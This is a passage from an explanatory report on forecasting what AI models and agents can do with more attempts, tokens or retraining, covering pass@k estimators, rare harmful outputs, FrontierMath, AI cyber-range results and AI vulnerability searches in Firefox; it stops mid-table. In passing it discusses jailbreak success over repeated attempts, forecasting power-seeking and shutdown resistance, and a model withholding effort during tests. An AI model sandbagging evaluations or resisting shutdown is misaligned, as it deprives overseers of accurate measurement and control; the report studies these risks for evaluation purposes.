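Putting the observed success rate in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, instead use an unbiased estimator that they credit to Chen and colleagues (2021). For c successes in n attempts, it is

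1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain neither success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78 percent. Using 0.2 for p would give 67 percent.

The estimator works only when k is no larger than n, and it gives zero for a task the model has never solved. Forecasts for more attempts than the tester has made require an assumption about tasks with very low probabilities of success.

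On any single task, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. But earlier researchers had found that the average failure rate over a whole benchmark falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of k. (Strictly, the power law applies to minus the logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly the same as the failure rate when failures are rare.) Schaeffer and colleagues explain this by the spread in difficulty. If every task had a p of 0.5, only 0.1 percent would remain unsolved after ten attempts. If p instead varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, the average failure rate is

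∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1),

which is 9 percent after ten attempts and 1 percent after 100. The easy tasks drop out quickly, and most of those still unsolved after k attempts have a p below or not far above 1/k.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this. The average failure rate falls as k^(−b) if the share of tasks with a success probability near p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. When b is 1, the probabilities near zero are spread evenly, as in the example. When b is 0.3, the probabilities are concentrated near zero, and halving the failure rate takes about ten times as many attempts.

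They checked the explanation against two existing sets of results. In one, an older family of open models called Pythia attempted 128 mathematics problems. In the other, researchers repeatedly tried to get past several models' safety training (jailbreak them) with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with repeated attempts, while the average across problems or requests usually followed a power law. For Llama 3 8B, the average fell faster than any power law because the attackers succeeded with every request within their budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the decline.

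This also suggests a better way to forecast, which is to fit a curve to how the success probabilities vary across tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues did this instead of extending a line fitted to the average. Tasks with no successes still contribute to the fit because the tester knows how many there are, even if their probabilities are too small to measure. On artificial data that followed a known power law, the new method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error from extending the line. The line needed 100 to 10,000 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

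The test on artificial data could not show whether real tasks follow such a curve near zero. The fitted curves give every task some chance of being solved, so their forecasts always approach 100 percent as the number of attempts grows. If a model has failed 100 times on each of 20 tasks, its chance of success per attempt might be one in 1,000 on all of them, or zero on half of them. Enough further attempts would distinguish these possibilities, but the results so far barely favor either.

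### Forecasting behavior too rare to appear in a test

Developers face a similar problem with harmful behavior. They may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to users who send billions. If the test finds no harmful answers, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the rate of harmful answers, which would still allow millions of them.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same 1,000 queries by estimating how close each one came to producing a bad answer. In most of their tests, they calculated the probability that the model would respond with a particular harmful sentence. They didn't need to sample for this, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in the sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. A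 fuzzer's record has no comparable measure, because an input that just misses a bug usually looks like any other.

The forecast relies on the queries most likely to produce the sentence. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing it, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the highest probability will be about 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit such a trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

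They had another model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous substances. They then made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of the queries and compared them with results for 10,000 or more. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors. The last column is for a simpler method, which fits a log-normal-type curve to all the probabilities instead of only the highest:

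| Quantity forecast | Fit to the ten highest | Fit to all |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most dangerous query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 20 | 320 |

For the most dangerous query, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error, a factor of 50, covers the same forecasts, the rest were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Because most of the probabilities were tiny, the forecasts were still off by less than two percentage points on average. Underestimating the danger gives developers false confidence, and the method did so 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

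In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key term from the instructions. They correctly predicted, in 75 percent of cases, whether the larger set would include a query whose answers contained a key term more than half the time. They also used multiple-choice questions to forecast whether a change in the developer's instructions to a model would lead it to seek power or resist being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such behavior were off by five percentage points on average, but a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in an open-ended situation.

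None of these forecasts extended more than about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six. They also assume that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers change their queries when earlier ones fail. A model that withholds effort during a test also breaks the sampling assumption, because its test answers come from a different distribution than its answers in use.

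### How much of FrontierMath was within reach

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. The hardest are in Tier 4, and the others are in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) estimates how many of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 the models of October 2025 could solve if they had many more attempts. The table gives the share solved at least once:

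| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 27% | 34% | 40% | 45% | 49% | |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one percentage point less than the one before. The last doubling for GPT-5 added 1.5 points, so on this trend another would add 0.5 and the gains would then stop. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would probably never reach 50 percent, but could not rule out very slow growth without a limit. If minus the logarithm of the success rate instead kept falling as a power law at the pace of the last doubling, GPT-5 would pass 50 percent after about 220 runs and reach 70 percent after about 35 million. Both figures are rough because the last doubling added only four newly solved problems.

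As a check, Epoch AI randomly picked ten problems that no model had solved and had GPT-5 try each one another 100 times. All 1,000 attempts failed. By the 3/n rule, GPT-5's average chance of solving these problems is at most 0.3 percent per attempt. With a 0.3 percent chance, it would still typically solve a problem within a few hundred attempts. Epoch AI gives a similar example of a ten-step proof in which the model gets each step right half the time. The model would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem, and Epoch AI would still count that as within reach.

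Adding runs by other models brought the total to 165 problems, or 57 percent. ChatGPT Agent, the only model with web search, solved 14 that no other model did, while 32 runs of GPT-5 contributed only one. Epoch AI allowed about seven more percentage points for further runs of these two models and guessed another six for the rest, which gave the ceiling of 70 percent. Epoch AI also sorted the runs into six groups, and 25 problems were solved in only one group. If each group is treated as one run, the first-order jackknife adds these 25 to the 165, giving an estimate of 190 problems, or 66 percent, which is close to the ceiling.

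Scores have since gone far above that ceiling. A June 2026 post by the company Digital Applied (2026) gives the best results on a corrected version of the benchmark. The 2025 figures for Tier 4 come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and cover only two runs of GPT-5 Pro:

| | Single run, 2025 | Solved at least once, 2025 | Best reported score, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 29% | 57% | about 87% |
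| Tier 4 | 13% | 17% | about 88% |

This does not refute the estimate, which concerned further runs of models that existed in October 2025. Epoch AI expected newer models to score 70 percent in the first half of 2026. The ceiling also did not apply to Tier 4. There, two runs of GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each and eight between them, so both runs solved four of the same problems. The Lincoln–Petersen formula then gives an estimate of 6 × 6/4 = 9 problems out of 48 that GPT-5 Pro could solve. That may well have been about right for GPT-5 Pro, but eight months later Claude Fable 5 solved about 88 percent of the tier.

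Epoch AI had suggested checking whether future gains came from problems that models had already solved at least once or from ones that none had solved. A model that reliably solved every problem on the 2025 list would score about 58 percent on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. The other 29 points must come from problems that no model had solved by then.

Some of those problems may have gone unsolved only because the benchmark contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the new version corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. The corrections affected about 40 percent of problems, while in 2025 Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10 percent, though some corrections may not have changed an answer. Digital Applied reports that all scores are higher on the new version, which suggests that the old one had marked some correct answers wrong. A model cannot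 solve a problem with a wrong answer key, however many times it is run, so the estimated ceiling partly reflected errors in the benchmark. The totals alone do not show how many of the 29 points come from the corrections and how many from better models.

### More tokens for each attempt

The number of attempts matters less for an agent if each one is too short. Testers usually stop an attempt after a fixed number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes. If a task takes 30 million tokens, no number of attempts capped at 10 million tokens can solve it. An estimate of pass@k from short attempts therefore cannot show what longer ones would achieve.

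The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much the cap on tokens affects success at cybersecurity tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra tokens. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

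This resembles what Böhme and Falk found when they ran fuzzers on more machines, and the explanation may be similar. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) shows that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take a person an hour require millions of tokens, and those that take a week require billions. A test whose tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from minutes to days would therefore produce this pattern.

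The token cap can greatly change how capable a model seems. AISI estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. For the strongest models, this length was roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

Whether the gains level off depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares token budgets on seven benchmarks. On one, a set of 71 cybersecurity tasks in which the agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The paper counts a model as still improving if its last doubling of tokens implies a gain of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase. That is a low bar, because with five attempts at each task, two successes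 after the 25 millionth token are enough to clear it.

Three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The other two had leveled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it lacked the ability to get further, and Claude Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the 32 steps. AISI expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

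Outside cybersecurity, some curves flattened. On a medical benchmark, every model leveled off within 16,000 tokens. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. Results on FrontierMath were mixed. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average, though on only 12 problems. GPT-5 leveled off early, consistent with Epoch AI's estimate for that model, but most newer models kept improving.

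McFadyen and colleagues also separate how reliably a model solves tasks from which tasks it can solve at all. They count a task as solvable only if at least two attempts succeed, to rule out a single lucky success. That makes sense when comparing models, but it discards the singletons (tasks solved exactly once), which are the best evidence of how many more tasks further attempts would solve.

AISI is working on ways to use runs with small budgets to forecast how a model would perform with a large one, and on a test for whether a budget is large enough to show what a model can do. Such forecasts would still apply only to the model whose runs they were based on. AISI also built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cybersecurity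 safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 percent. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the cyber range to hold for much longer.

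## What can be bounded when a learned policy directs the search

The 12 successful runs against Zero Energy are evidence about one fixed version of GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent that changes its approach as it learns, or that its developers retrain between runs, has no single success rate to estimate. The corrections for greybox fuzzers do not help much, because they assume that the next input will resemble recent ones. Three inequalities can still be proved. One holds for any policy but describes only the runs already made. The other two cover future runs but require a limit on how much the policy can change.

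### Runs that have already happened

Suppose an agent makes m runs and none of them finds a new kind. Before each run, the policy and the record so far determine the probability that the run will find one. Call these probabilities d₁, …, dₘ. With confidence 1 − δ, their average was at most ln(1/δ)/m. This bound holds even if the probabilities are unknown and each depends on everything that happened before.

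To prove this, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes everything before each run on the run finding nothing new. At fair odds, a win multiplies the money by 1/(1 − d), and a loss takes all of it. The gambler's expected wealth therefore stays at $1 after every run, whatever the policy does. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.) The chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, because a gambler who stopped there would still have an expected wealth of only $1. If all m runs find nothing new, the wealth is

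1/[(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₘ)] ≥ e^(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ),

since 1/(1 − d) is never less than e^d. So there is at most a chance of δ that the runs all find nothing new even though their probabilities add up to ln(1/δ) or more.

For 1,000 runs and 95 percent confidence, the limit is 0.3 percent. This is the 3/n rule again, but it doesn't assume that the runs are independent or that the distribution stays fixed. However, the limit applies only to the average chance across the runs. When the agent makes 20 different attempts and repeats each one 50 times with trivial changes, the repeats have almost no chance of finding anything. The 20 fresh attempts could each have had a 15 percent chance and the average would still be about 0.3 percent, because their probabilities add up to 3, the same total as 1,000 runs at 0.3 percent each.

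The tester also has to choose the starting point without looking at the results. In the invented bug search, the bound can't simply be applied to the last dry spell, because the 60 runs that found a new bug split the search into up to 61 dry spells, and luck alone would have made some of them long. One remedy is to divide the permitted error δ among the spells, giving δ/(j(j + 1)) to the j-th. For the 61st spell, the limit is then 11.2/m instead of 3/m.

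If the search distribution is fixed, the discovery probability can only fall as the search goes on, so a limit on its past average also applies to the next run. This doesn't hold for a learned policy, which can change where it searches. Suppose an agent spends 1,000 sessions on a program's file parser, which has no bugs, and then turns to the network code, where each session has a 50 percent chance of finding one. The average discovery probability over the first 1,000 sessions is zero, which is within the limit, but the probability for the next session is 50 percent.

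### A searcher at most K times likelier

To say anything about the next run, the tester has to assume something about how far the policy can move. The simplest assumption is that the new searcher is at most K times as likely as the old one to produce any particular outcome. Adding up over all the outcomes that would count as new gives

new discovery probability ≤ K × old discovery probability.

If the old searcher has at most a 0.3 percent chance of finding something new and K is 10, the new one has at most a 3 percent chance.

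K is known, for example, when the new searcher draws k samples from the old one and keeps the best by any standard. It can only output one of those samples, and each has the old probability of being any given outcome. Its chance of producing that outcome is therefore at most k times the old chance, so K = k.

K can grow very quickly with the number of steps in a run. If a new policy is at most 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take any given step, then over 100 steps K can be as high as 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Multiplying 0.3 percent by 13,800 gives far more than 100 percent, so the bound is useless. The old searcher would have to make about 41,000 runs without a new find to bring the bound for the new one below 100 percent, and about 4.1 million to bring it down to 1 percent.

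The 10,000 hidden bugs show the effect of a large K. Each had a one in 100 million chance of turning up in a run, so a record of 1,000 runs looked the same with or without them. Suppose a new searcher finds each bug with probability 0.001 per run, making K 100,000 for each. This could happen if, for example, it has worked out how to log in to a part of the program that the first searcher almost never entered. One run will find ten of these bugs on average, and 1,000 runs will find 10,000 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), or about 6,300 different bugs.

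### When only the average change is known

A tester often cannot find K, because it depends on the single outcome whose probability rose the most, and that outcome may never appear in a sample. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, used earlier to measure adaptive bias, is easier to estimate because it is an average, here of ln(new probability/old probability) over the new searcher's outcomes. Developers can estimate it by sampling from the new model if they can compute both models' probabilities, and some penalize it during training.

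Let p be the old discovery probability and q the new one. Sorting all outcomes into just two groups, new finds and everything else, cannot increase the divergence, so

KL ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The terms that involve only q add up to at least −ln 2, and the term (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)) is never negative. What remains is KL ≥ q ln(1/p) − ln 2, or

q ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

For p = 0.003 and a KL divergence of 1, the short formula gives 1.69/5.81, or 29 percent. Solving the earlier inequality exactly gives 27 percent, and a searcher can reach that figure by making new finds 91 times as likely and everything else less likely. The short formula is cruder for small changes. With a divergence of zero, meaning nothing has changed, it still gives an upper bound of 12 percent.

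The table compares the limits on the new discovery probability:

| Old discovery probability | K = 10 | K = 13,800 | KL = 1 | KL = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | No limit | 29% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | No limit | 18% | 62% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 1.4% | 12% | 41% |
| One in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.0014% | 8% | 27% |

Searching ten times as long without a new find makes the bound ten times as tight if there is a limit on K, but barely tightens it if there is a limit only on the average, because the bound then depends on p only through its logarithm.

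The divergence between real agents can be very large. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared agents before and after reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. On command-line tasks, the original model gave the trained agent's individual actions only moderately lower probabilities than its own. But over a whole successful session, the natural logarithms of the probability ratios added up to about 228, so the trained agent was typically about 10⁹⁹ times as likely as the original to write that exact session. If this were typical of all its sessions, the KL bound would be uninformative unless p were below about 10⁻⁹⁹.

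That figure greatly overstates the change in what the agent can find, because a vast number of differently worded sessions can end in the same result. If the original agent solves a task 5 percent of the time and the trained one 40 percent, K for solving the task is only 8, however large K is for the transcripts. K for kinds is much more useful to a tester than K for transcripts, but measuring it requires running the new agent on tasks that the old one solves at least sometimes.

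### Retraining on accepted discoveries

For example, K can be derived in the NOVA model of Avestimehr and colleagues. In each round, a model generates a batch of candidates, such as proofs. A verifier accepts some of them, the accepted ones go into an archive, and the developers retrain the model on the archive.

When applied to one batch, Good–Turing estimates the chance that another candidate from the same model would differ from everything in that batch. That candidate could still be invalid or already in the archive. Suppose 400 of 1,000 candidates appear exactly once, and of those 400, 250 are invalid, 145 are already in the archive and five are valid and new. Good–Turing gives 40 percent. If none of the repeated candidates is valid and new, valid new candidates make up 0.5 percent of the batch. Avestimehr and colleagues show that this share is an unbiased estimate of the chance that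 another candidate from the current model would be valid and new. The estimate requires a reliable verifier and a complete archive, and it stops applying once the developers retrain the model.

Retraining can also stop the system from making discoveries that were once easy. In the simplest version of the model, each round multiplies the probability of everything in the archive by a constant and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. For example, a system might produce one proof per round and start out equally likely to prove theorem A or theorem B. If it proves A first and each retraining doubles the odds of A against B, the chance of proving B in the following rounds is 1/3, 1/5, 1/9, 1/17 and so on. These chances shrink so fast that the system has a 42 percent probability of never proving B, although the original model would have proved it in about half of its attempts. Avestimehr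 and colleagues prove in general that an undiscovered item can be lost in this way whenever its disadvantage keeps compounding.

A long run without new discoveries is then consistent with the gambler's bound, since the discovery probability really has become tiny. But the retraining made it tiny, and a fresh copy of the original model might find something at once.

In the model, anchoring remedies this by also pulling the system back toward a fixed base distribution at each retraining. Let η be the strength of the reinforcement, L the largest difference between the scores of two candidates, and λ the strength of the pull. On a logarithmic scale, each round keeps a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the accumulated distortion and adds at most ηL/(1 + λ). If the system starts at the base distribution, the distortion therefore never exceeds C = ηL/λ, and every candidate's probability stays between e^(−C)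 and e^C times its base value.

So K can be e^C, however many rounds there are. In the example with two theorems, η is ln 2 and L is 1, so an anchor with λ = 1 gives K = 2. The chance of proving B then never falls below 25 percent, so the system is certain to prove it eventually. If the base model has at most a 0.3 percent chance of producing anything new, every later version has at most a 0.6 percent chance. A weaker anchor gives much looser bounds, since K is 148 when C is 5 and about 22,000 when C is 10.

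This depends on real retraining behaving like the formula, and Avestimehr and colleagues note that they have not modeled how neural networks learn. Anchoring also can't make a candidate possible if the base distribution gives it zero probability. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so its practical limit is the set of candidates it has a realistic chance of producing with the available computing. Human experts can change this set by suggesting where to look or by adding candidates of their own. For the bound, a search that uses their help counts as a new searcher, whose K may be large.

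The verifier's mistakes become more serious as new discoveries become rarer. Let U be the chance that a candidate is invalid and M the chance that it is valid and new. If the verifier accepts a share a of invalid candidates and a share r of valid ones, there are about aU/(rM) false acceptances for every real discovery it accepts. Suppose half of all candidates are invalid, and the verifier accepts 1 percent of those and all valid ones. When 10 percent of candidates are valid and new, there is one false acceptance for every 20 discoveries. When only 0.1 percent are, there are five false acceptances for every discovery. To keep false acceptances to a tenth of all new entries, the verifier could then accept only about one in 4,500 invalid candidates.

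If the developers then retrain on the archive, the model produces more of the same errors. Formal proof checkers such as Lean avoid this problem, except when the formal statement doesn't express what its author intended. Bug reports checked only by another language model lack this protection.

The bound on distortion also explains why the D^α cost law still holds after retraining with an anchor. This requires the earlier condition on the verifier, a power-law tail in the valid part of the base distribution, and a system that never loses an accepted discovery. Anchoring then keeps the overall distribution of valid candidates within a factor of e^(2C) of the base distribution, so the exponent stays the same. The law does not determine the constant, which can vary widely if C is large. It also applies to the expected number of discoveries and does not predict when the next one will come.

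### Does reinforcement learning reach beyond the base model?

How large K is in real training has to be determined by experiment. Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that the original, or base, model could not solve even with many attempts.

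Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that for the most part it could not. They compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. One of their experiments followed a model with seven billion parameters through training and tested it on 821 mathematics problems:

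| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate for a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the final model solved about 43 fewer problems than the base model. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all among the 23. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's advantage. For the competition problems that the base model solved less than 5 percent of the time, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge.

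If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts and the trained model solves it every time, K for that problem is 256. The results suggest that K was at most a few hundred for most of what these trained models could do, or about a thousand for the competition problems, on which the models had up to 1,024 attempts. A tester could have discovered nearly all of these abilities in advance by running the base model more often. Yue and colleagues also report that the base model gave the trained model's answers high probabilities, but they checked this on only two problems.

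The training method may explain this. A common version samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards each answer according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every answer is wrong, none exceeds the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight answers per group and 20 passes through the problems, a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 15 percent chance of producing a correct answer, unless training on other problems helps. In their experiments on five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. A version that also gave the model a few worked solutions from a stronger teacher raised it by 9.8 points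 over the base model. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's reasoning extended what a model could solve. In both cases, the new ability may have come from the teacher.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal argument that this kind of training cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. This obstacle is weaker when a model can learn the parts of a solution from easier problems, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new abilities in this way. In the earlier example of a ten-step proof, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 percent, the model completes the proof 35 percent of the time. K is 1.8 for each step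 but about 360 for the whole proof. A few decisions may account for much of such a change. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), replacing a small share of a base model's tokens with the trained model's choices kept most of the gain in accuracy, and with 256 attempts the combination solved more problems than the trained model.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply to Yue and colleagues that a fall in the total number of problems a model can solve can hide real gains. They followed problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row and found that some became solvable during training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Chance alone would produce some changes in both directions, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row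 37 percent of the time. They also trained a model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, penalizing the wrong answers. They left out the other problems because a model that solves a problem in one of eight attempts will almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on it cannot add to the problems the model can solve and may narrow the range of its answers. On the harder benchmarks, the model trained this way solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did.

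Their final method mostly ignores problems the model can already solve. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the share solved within 256 attempts rose from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, the share rose by at most 0.4 points. Ordinary training had reduced the share by up to ten points, so it is clearer that the method prevented this loss than that it produced a gain.

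Outside mathematics, repeated sampling from a base model can fall well short of a trained model. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) tested models that rate the quality of images. The best of 512 answers from the base model was worse than a single answer from the trained one. Much of this advantage shrank or disappeared on images unlike those in training.

### Agents that act over many steps

Yue and colleagues suggested that training might extend what a model can do if the model could interact with an environment over many turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with an agent that searches a small set of documents. On 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained agent solved five that the base agent had failed 64 times and lost one that the base agent had solved. They conclude that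 reinforcement learning extended the agent's abilities. But if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. On mathematics problems, where the agent had no search tool and training had no overall effect, it gained three and lost three. Questions with two independent searches also gave five gains and one loss. The two kinds of search question together gave ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, so training may well have had an effect, but a small one.

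The November 2026 results of Zhu and colleagues are clearer. They trained agents on several kinds of task, and the trained agents stayed ahead of the base models with up to 128 attempts. The advantage depended on how many turns each attempt could take. These are the percentages of tasks that one model with eight billion parameters solved within eight attempts:

| Task | Base, a quarter of the turns | Trained, a quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
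|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a path across a map | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| Programming | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| Using software tools | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| Querying databases | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

In tests with a smaller model, the trained and base agents chose their next action from the same situations. The trained agent's choice was better in only 43 percent of cases on the maps and 47 percent in programming, but right after a mistake it was better about two thirds of the time. When both agents had to continue from the same programming mistakes, the trained one succeeded in 38.5 percent of cases and the base model in 22.9 percent. An agent that recovers from its errors can complete long tasks that another agent almost never completes, even if the two behave similarly at most steps. A tester who compares them only in short sessions could therefore badly underestimate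 K for long sessions.

These studies suggest that reinforcement learning on single answers mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, and that the change in reach can be larger for agents. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and much less training than the strongest models of 2026 receive, so they don't provide a value of K for the next release of a leading model.

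### More runs or a better searcher

The difference between a compute-limited and a capability-limited agent comes down to how its chance of finding a kind compares with the number of runs it can afford. The table gives the chance of finding one particular bug. In the last two columns, a new searcher is K times as likely to find the bug in each run, up to a maximum of 100 percent:

| Old chance per run | 1,000 runs | 100,000 runs | 1,000 runs, K = 256 | 1,000 runs, K = 100,000 |
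|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 10% | 23% | 100% |
| One in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 63% |

The same agent can be compute-limited for some bugs in a program and capability-limited for others. If it misses the first bug, it is compute-limited, because 100 times as many runs would almost certainly find that bug. For the last bug, it is capability-limited at any budget in the table. If its owner can pay for a billion runs, it is compute-limited for that bug too, so the distinction depends on the budget as well as the agent.

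A record of 1,000 runs will usually contain none of these three bugs, so we cannot tell from it which kind of limit applies. Longer runs of the same agent can reveal the bugs that just take more searching to find, and they also provide evidence about a successor. If K is 256, the successor's 1,000 runs will hit any given bug no more often, on average, than 256,000 runs of the old agent would.

Forecasting how many bugs the successor will find is therefore about as hard as forecasting the results of a search 256 times as long, which is far beyond the roughly sevenfold range that 1,000 runs can support. Putting an upper limit on the successor's discovery probability is easier. With a K of 256, a limit of 1 percent requires about 77,000 runs in which the old agent, under an unchanged policy, finds nothing.

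## Firefox, Linux and curl: successive AI searches of the same code

In 2026, several generations of AI models searched the same programs for vulnerabilities, which provided some direct evidence of what newer models find in code that older ones have already searched. The most detailed record is for the web browser Firefox, because its developer, Mozilla, has explained which methods found which bugs. Firefox was also a demanding test, since security researchers and fuzzers had been looking for bugs in it for many years.

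### Three searches of Firefox

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of these searches, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. The model began with the JavaScript engine, which runs the code that websites send to the browser, then moved on to other areas, covering nearly 6,000 files in all. According to Anthropic, it reported its first flaw after 20 minutes, and produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser while staff were checking and submitting that one. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send everything without checking each case first, and received 112 reports. Most of the other 90 reports seem to have described real bugs that did not affect security, since Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) says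 that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs.

Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing tools. The system gives each agent one file and tells it, in effect, that the file contains a bug. The agent then writes and runs test cases to check possible bugs. Mozilla first used this system with Opus 4.6 and later with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had given only to selected organizations. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits Mythos with finding 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150, released in April.

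In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities. OpenAI says the model found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated as high severity (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026).

| Searcher | Vulnerabilities | Rated high severity |
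|---|---|---|
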